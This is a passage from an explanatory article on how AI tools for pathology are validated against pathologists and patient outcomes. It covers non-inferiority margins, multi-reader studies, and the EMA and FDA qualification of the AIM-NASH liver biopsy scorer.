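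The lymphocyte studies largely avoid this problem, because the researchers scored stored slides after the trials, so the scores could not have influenced treatment. The treatments still affected who did well, as the pertuzumab results show. Researchers can remove part of that effect by choosing patients who had less treatment. *Tumor-Infiltrating Lymphocytes in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (2024) pooled patients from 13 centres who had received local treatment but no chemotherapy. Researchers could not ethically do the same for melanoma, because they would have to leave suspicious lesions in place.

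Follow-up also takes years. APHINITY's results cover six years, and by the time a new trial had run that long, the AI under test would be out of date. Using stored slides from old trials avoids the wait, but those patients received the treatments of the time, and according to EMJ, the findings still need checking with current HER2 drugs. Some researchers use an earlier outcome. Nader-Marta, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic value of visually and computationally-assessed tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes*, looked at whether triple-negative cancers responded to chemotherapy given before surgery. Pathologists' scores and a computed score were both associated with the response, and the computed score did no better. Measuring response takes months instead of years, but a good response doesn't guarantee long survival.

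Finally, a correct reading may not predict a patient's outcome. *Deep learning and manual assessment show that the absolute mitotic count does not contain prognostic information in triple-negative breast cancer* (2019) used counts from three human observers and an AI trained with PHH3-based labels. Survival can't show who counted best in those tumours, because even a perfect count wouldn't predict it.

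An AI can predict survival accurately and still confuse two diseases. Suppose that two cancers have the same five-year survival but need different drugs. An AI trained to predict survival would not need to tell them apart, and it could mix them up in every case without losing accuracy. If doctors used its output to choose treatment, patients would receive the wrong drugs and their survival would change as a result. A study of stored slides would not show this, because doctors had already chosen the right treatment using the original diagnosis. In such a study, a pathologist who named the cancers correctly would look no better than the AI.

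## How is equal performance tested, and what have regulators accepted?

Laboratory tests and patient outcomes settle only some diagnoses, so most developers still have to show that their AI performs as well as pathologists. A common shortcut is to call the two equal if the difference between them is not statistically significant.

### A study too small to tell

Suppose a pathologist and an AI read the same 50 slides. The pathologist is right on 45 and the AI on 40. Both are right on 38, so the pathologist alone is right on 7 slides and the AI alone on 2. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2 would occur about 18% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%, so this one is not significant, although the AI makes twice as many errors.

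A confidence interval shows how little the study has established. If *b* is the number of slides on which only the pathologist is right, *c* the number on which only the AI is right, and *n* the number of slides, then

difference = (c − b) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

95% confidence interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error

The difference is −10 percentage points, with an interval from −21 to +1, so the AI could be far worse than the pathologist or very slightly better. Smaller studies are more likely to be inconclusive in this way, so a developer who relies on "no significant difference" benefits from testing fewer slides. The same doubt applies to the three prostate AIs that seemed indistinguishable from pathologists on 59 slides.

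### Non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the AI. It has four steps:

1. Before the test, choose a margin, the largest shortfall that would be acceptable.
2. Estimate the difference between the AI's score and the pathologists'.
3. Calculate the confidence interval for that difference.
4. Call the AI non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

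The table applies a margin of 5 points to the study above and to two larger ones.

| Slides | Only pathologist right | Only AI right | Difference in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 2 | −10 (−21 to +1) | No | No |
| 500 | 70 | 20 | −10 (−14 to −6) | Yes, AI worse | No |
| 2,000 | 140 | 100 | −2 (−3.5 to −0.5) | Yes, AI worse | Yes |

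The AI in the last row is both significantly worse and non-inferior because the study was large enough to measure its 2-point shortfall precisely, and the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a shortfall of up to 5 points. If the whole confidence interval lay above zero, they could call the AI superior. The interchangeability test works the same way, but it replaces a pathologist with the AI and compares disagreement instead of accuracy.

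A finding of equal performance depends on the margin, which is how much worse than its comparator an AI can be and still pass. A margin of 5 points of sensitivity allows up to five more missed cancers in every 100, which may be too many for a first diagnosis but tolerable for a second check. Margins can also add up, because if each new AI only has to come within 5 points of the last one, the third in the series could be 15 points worse than the pathologists.

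### When pathologists set a low bar

The same non-inferiority margin is much more lenient where pathologists agree poorly. Suppose unaided pathologists agree with an expert panel at a kappa of 0.67 on one biopsy feature and 0.30 on another, and the margin is 0.10 for both. In a large enough study, an AI could pass with a kappa just above 0.57 on the first feature and just above 0.20 on the second. That is about 85% of the pathologists' kappa on the first feature but only two-thirds on the second, where the AI's agreement with the panel would be close to chance.

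A similar problem arises when researchers base the test on how much pathologists differ from one another. *High-Throughput Truthing (HTT)* (Gallas, Elfer and colleagues, 2021) outlines such a test for immune cells in breast tumours. It uses limits of agreement, the range that contains about 95% of the differences between two pathologists' scores. An algorithm would pass if its own limits stayed within the pathologists' limits plus a margin, perhaps 5 points.

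In pilot data from Gallas and colleagues, the limits were widest for regions with many immune cells, at about 66 points either way on a 100-point scale. An algorithm could therefore differ from pathologists by 70 points in those regions and still pass. Using a panel of four pathologists narrowed the limits only to 63 points. The slides describe work in progress, and Gallas and colleagues left open whether such limits are clinically acceptable.

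### Readers and cases are both samples

Most confidence intervals allow for the fact that other slides would have given a slightly different result. Other pathologists would have too. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several pathologists read the same set of cases, and the analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger groups. If R pathologists each read the same C cases, then

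variance of their average accuracy = V(readers) / R + V(cases) / C + V(rest) / (R × C)

V(readers) measures how much pathologists differ in skill, V(cases) how much cases differ in difficulty, and V(rest) the remaining variation, such as one pathologist's trouble with one particular slide. Adding cases shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

Suppose pathologists average 85% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between them. V(readers) is then 0.06², or 0.0036. Let V(cases) be 0.05 and V(rest) be 0.074.

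| Pathologists | Cases | Uncertainty if only the cases count as a sample | Uncertainty if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | ±1.6 points | ±5.5 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | ±0.5 points | ±5.3 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.0 points |

Using ten times as many cases barely reduces the uncertainty, while using four times as many pathologists nearly halves it. A paper that reports ±1.6 points from five pathologists gives a precise estimate for those five but much less information about pathologists in general.

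A study design is more efficient when the same pathologists read the cases with and without an AI. Comparing each pathologist with themselves largely cancels out differences in skill, leaving the variation in how much the AI helps each person.

### Four scores for a liver biopsy

The European and US drug regulators have both ruled on an AI that scores liver biopsies for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH). In MASH, fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring, which can progress to cirrhosis or liver cancer. The disease was called non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH) until 2023, so the AI appears in the literature as both AIM-NASH and AIM-MASH.

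Pathologists' scores determine which patients may join drug trials for MASH and, after a second biopsy months later, whether the drug has worked. Three of the four features they score add up to an activity score from 0 to 8. Trials typically require a total of at least 4, with at least 1 point for each of the three.

The table gives linearly weighted kappas for agreement between pathologists in three earlier studies cited in the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025).

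| Feature | What it is | Scale | 2005 study (32 cases) | 2019 study (446 cases) | 2020 study (678 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat in liver cells | 0–3 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of immune cells among the liver cells | 0–3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0–2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fibrosis | Scarring, up to cirrhosis | 0–4 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

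Pathologists agree fairly well on fat and usually on scarring, but poorly on inflammation. In the 2020 study, the kappa between pathologists' own earlier and later inflammation scores was only 0.23.

A 2021 conference paper mislabelled the 2005 and 2019 figures as quadratic kappas. PathAI, the company that makes AIM-NASH, contacted the researchers and established that the figures were linear. When the 2021 paper compared two panels on the same fibrosis scores, the linear kappa was 0.71 and the quadratic kappa was 0.82.

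Unreliable scores make an effective drug look weaker. Suppose a drug clears the disease in 30% of patients and a placebo in 10%. If a pathologist recognises 70% of the cleared biopsies and wrongly reports clearance in 15% of the others, the trial will record clearance in 31.5% of patients on the drug and 20.5% on the placebo. The measured difference is 11 points instead of 20, so the company needs many more patients to detect it. Trials therefore often use several pathologists per biopsy, which is slow and expensive.

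### How PathAI built and tested AIM-NASH

PathAI trained AIM-NASH in two stages. First, 76 pathologists made 116,346 annotations marking features on slides, and neural networks learned from these to label every point in an image. A second kind of network then learned to turn the pattern of labels into the four scores, using scores from ten liver pathologists. During training, this network separately estimated each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, and it leaves those estimates out when it scores new slides. This removes the ten pathologists' individual tendencies but not any tendency they all share.

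Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, describe the main validation, which used biopsies from completed drug trials. PathAI enrolled 1,501 samples from trials of three drugs, none of which it had used to train the system. Three groups of liver pathologists took part:

- Five wrote the reference. They worked in two panels, and each panel read about half of the cases. Two pathologists scored each biopsy, and a third, who could not see their scores, settled disagreements. If the third agreed with neither, the panel discussed the case.
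- Eight provided the human baseline. They scored the biopsies without the AI, with at least three of them reading each case.
- Six scored the biopsies with the AI's help, one final score per case.

The measure was each group's kappa with the reference, and the margin was 0.10. PathAI gave two reasons for this margin. Kappa scales usually divide agreement into bands 0.2 wide, such as "moderate" and "strong", and 0.10 is half a band. Also, in an earlier test, the kappas of three pairs of pathologists had differed by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the feature. The European Medicines Agency accepted both reasons. Neither is based on how large a shortfall would change the outcome of a drug trial or the care of a patient.

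| Feature | Unaided pathologists | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone | Gain with AIM-NASH's help (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

Pathologists with the AI were non-inferior on all four features and superior on inflammation and ballooning, the two on which pathologists agree least.

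The result for ballooning is solid because an earlier study of 607 other samples found a similar gain for the AI alone. The result for inflammation is not solid, because the AI had no significant lead in the earlier study. Its kappa for inflammation was 0.41, nearly the same as in the main study, but the unaided pathologists' kappa was 0.40 instead of 0.30, so the AI was superior in the main study because the human baseline was lower. When the European Medicines Agency asked about this, PathAI pointed to the main study's larger size and different mix of trials, and the agency accepted the explanation. The explanation may be right, but a company that had run only the earlier study could not have claimed superiority on inflammation.

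AIM-NASH is also much more consistent than pathologists. When PathAI scanned about 150 biopsies three times at one site, the AI gave the same score 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature, and across three sites it did so 85% to 91% of the time. Pairs of unaided pathologists gave the same score for 45% to 70% of biopsies. Consistency is valuable in a trial that compares biopsies before and after treatment, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because an AI that put every biopsy one fibrosis stage too high would be just as consistent.

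### One pathologist or a panel?

The European Medicines Agency doubted that individual pathologists were the right comparison. In a trial, AIM-NASH and one pathologist would replace a panel, so the AI ought to do as well as a panel. PathAI therefore ran an extra analysis that combined the unaided pathologists' scores for each biopsy into one panel score, using the score that at least two of the three gave or, if all three differed, the middle one. It then compared these panel scores with the reference.

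| Feature | Panel of unaided pathologists | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.75 | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Ballooning | 0.53 | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| Fibrosis | 0.72 | 0.65 | −0.09 |

(The reported differences don't all match the rounded kappas.)

Against the combined readings of three pathologists, the AI's large lead on inflammation disappears, and its lead on ballooning shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04. Combining the readings removed much of the noise that had made the individual baseline easy to beat. The AI is behind on steatosis and fibrosis, where pathologists agree best.

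Pulaski and colleagues report that the AI was still non-inferior on all four features. For fibrosis, this seems to mean only that the estimated difference, −0.09, was within the margin of 0.10. The main analysis used a stricter rule, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to be within the margin. For fibrosis, that lower end was about 0.03 below the estimate. A similar interval around −0.09 would reach −0.12, so the AI would probably have failed the stricter rule on fibrosis, the feature that best predicts patients' long-term outcomes. The European Medicines Agency noted that the AI's figures were somewhat lower than the panel's but found the analysis reassuring overall.

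### The early stages of scarring

Pathologists using the AI also missed the margin in PathAI's subgroup analysis of how well readers separated fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the later stages. Their agreement with the reference was a kappa of 0.50 when they used the AI and 0.54 when they did not. The interval for the difference ran from −0.13 to +0.04.

As a result, trials would probably admit some patients with too little scarring. Many MASH trials accept only stages 2 and 3. AI-assisted readers recognised 9 percentage points more of the biopsies that the reference put in those stages than unaided pathologists did, but they correctly excluded 9 points fewer of the others. The European Medicines Agency considered it debatable whether this was due to chance or a lasting fault. Stage 0 made up only 0.9% of the validation samples, and early stages were also scarce in the training data because most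 of the biopsies came from trials that had selected patients with more scarring.

PathAI promised to collect more early-stage cases. Until it has tested them, the overall fibrosis result mainly describes patients with advanced scarring.

### What the regulators decided

The European Medicines Agency has accepted AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist in phase 2 and 3 trials, for choosing patients and for measuring whether a drug has worked. It published a draft opinion for consultation in December 2024, adopted the final one on 27 February 2025 and issued a corrected version on 24 April. The opinion covers only the version that PathAI tested, used with slides scanned on one model of scanner. Drug companies must document any later change when they apply to market a drug, and a major change may need a new opinion. Because PathAI had produced all of its validation data in the United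 States, the agency also recommended that future tests include pathologists from other countries.

The FDA qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025, almost six years after PathAI first met with the agency about the tool. The FDA (2025) called it the first AI tool it had qualified for drug development. Any company developing a MASH drug can now use it, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*. PathAI (2025) calls the qualified product AIM-MASH AI Assist.

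The European opinion stresses that the AI was superior on two features, while the FDA says only that AI-assisted readings and individual pathologists agreed with the expert consensus to a similar degree. The FDA's more cautious wording better fits the weaker result on inflammation. Neither decision allows doctors to use AIM-NASH to diagnose patients outside trials, a use that Pulaski and colleagues say might require further training and validation.

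#### How much does the pathologist decide?

Both regulators keep a pathologist in charge. The FDA holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation and requires them to review the whole slide and the AI's output before accepting or rejecting its scores. In Europe, the pathologist must also look for signs of other disease and confirm that the sample is good enough to score.

The European rules for rejecting a score are loose, though. The AI's score stands if the pathologist would have scored the biopsy one point differently, and the biopsy goes to a second pathologist only if the difference is two points or more. In the validation, pathologists differed from the AI by one point on 15% to 22% of cases and by two on fewer than 2%. Their review therefore changed very few scores, which is why the columns for AIM-NASH alone and for pathologists with AIM-NASH are almost identical.

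One point is a large difference on these scales. One of the standard goals for a MASH drug is to improve fibrosis by a single stage, so the rule overrides pathologists on differences as large as the effect a trial is trying to measure. The rule is meant to keep individual pathologists' inconsistency out of the results, and it does. When several pathologists used the AI on the same slides, their kappas with one another were between 0.91 and 1, but they agreed so closely because nearly all of them had accepted the AI's answer.

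The European Medicines Agency saw a risk that the AI would in effect do most of the scoring. It advised drug companies to check whether a drug's effect looks different on slides the AI scored than on slides pathologists rescored.

PathAI also ran the AI, without a pathologist, on biopsies from completed trials. In a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin, the drug's effect was statistically significant with the AI's scores but not with the pathologist's. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, a drug the FDA has since approved, the effect was significant with both sets of scores, though the AI recorded fewer responses. It found a clear improvement in activity score in 41% of treated patients and 19% of those on placebo, compared with 56% and 26% for the trial's main pathologist. The agency found the results reassuring because the differences between the AI and the pathologists went in both directions. However,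 the results can't show whose scores were right in the pegbelfermin trial.

### Testing the pathologist with the tool

The FDA authorised its first AI for pathology, Paige Prostate, in September 2021 based on a different kind of study, in which sixteen pathologists read 527 slide images of prostate biopsies, once without the software and once with it. With the software, their detection rate on slides containing cancer rose by 7.3 percentage points, and they did no worse on benign slides.

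This design doesn't require the AI to equal a pathologist. An AI that is worse overall can still help by catching cancers that pathologists overlook, and even a non-inferior AI can be useless if it misses the same cancers they do. Each pathologist read the slides with and without the AI, so differences in skill between pathologists can't explain the gain. In the AIM-NASH validation, however, the groups with and without the AI were mostly different people.

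The Paige study has the usual limits of a reader test, and the software changed far fewer diagnoses when hospitals in England later used it.

Official guidance has since become more specific about this evidence. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices asked developers to explain how they established the reference standard, including how many clinicians took part and how much their judgments varied. It also asked for results by subgroup, such as age, sex, disease severity and the equipment used. The College of American Pathologists recommended in 2024 that laboratories check an AI on cases representative of their own patients before relying on it. A hospital that sees mostly early liver scarring, for instance, would learn little from AIM-NASH's overall result.

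### An AI that replaces a failed human score

For some newer tools, pathologists' scores are not a useful baseline. Montezuma, Oliveira and colleagues, in *What practicing pathologists and oncologists should know*, describe one such tool for lung cancer patients who might receive datopotamab deruxtecan, a drug that targets the protein TROP2. Pathologists' scores for the amount of TROP2 in the tumour had no clear relation to whether the drug worked.

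AstraZeneca's AI instead measures what share of each cell's stain is on its outer membrane. Pathologists can't judge this by eye across thousands of cells. In an early trial, tumours shrank substantially in 32.7% of the patients the AI classed as positive and in 10.3% of the others. The FDA has given the tool breakthrough device designation, which speeds up its review but does not authorise its use. An AI that matched the pathologists' TROP2 scores perfectly would not have helped choose patients for this drug.
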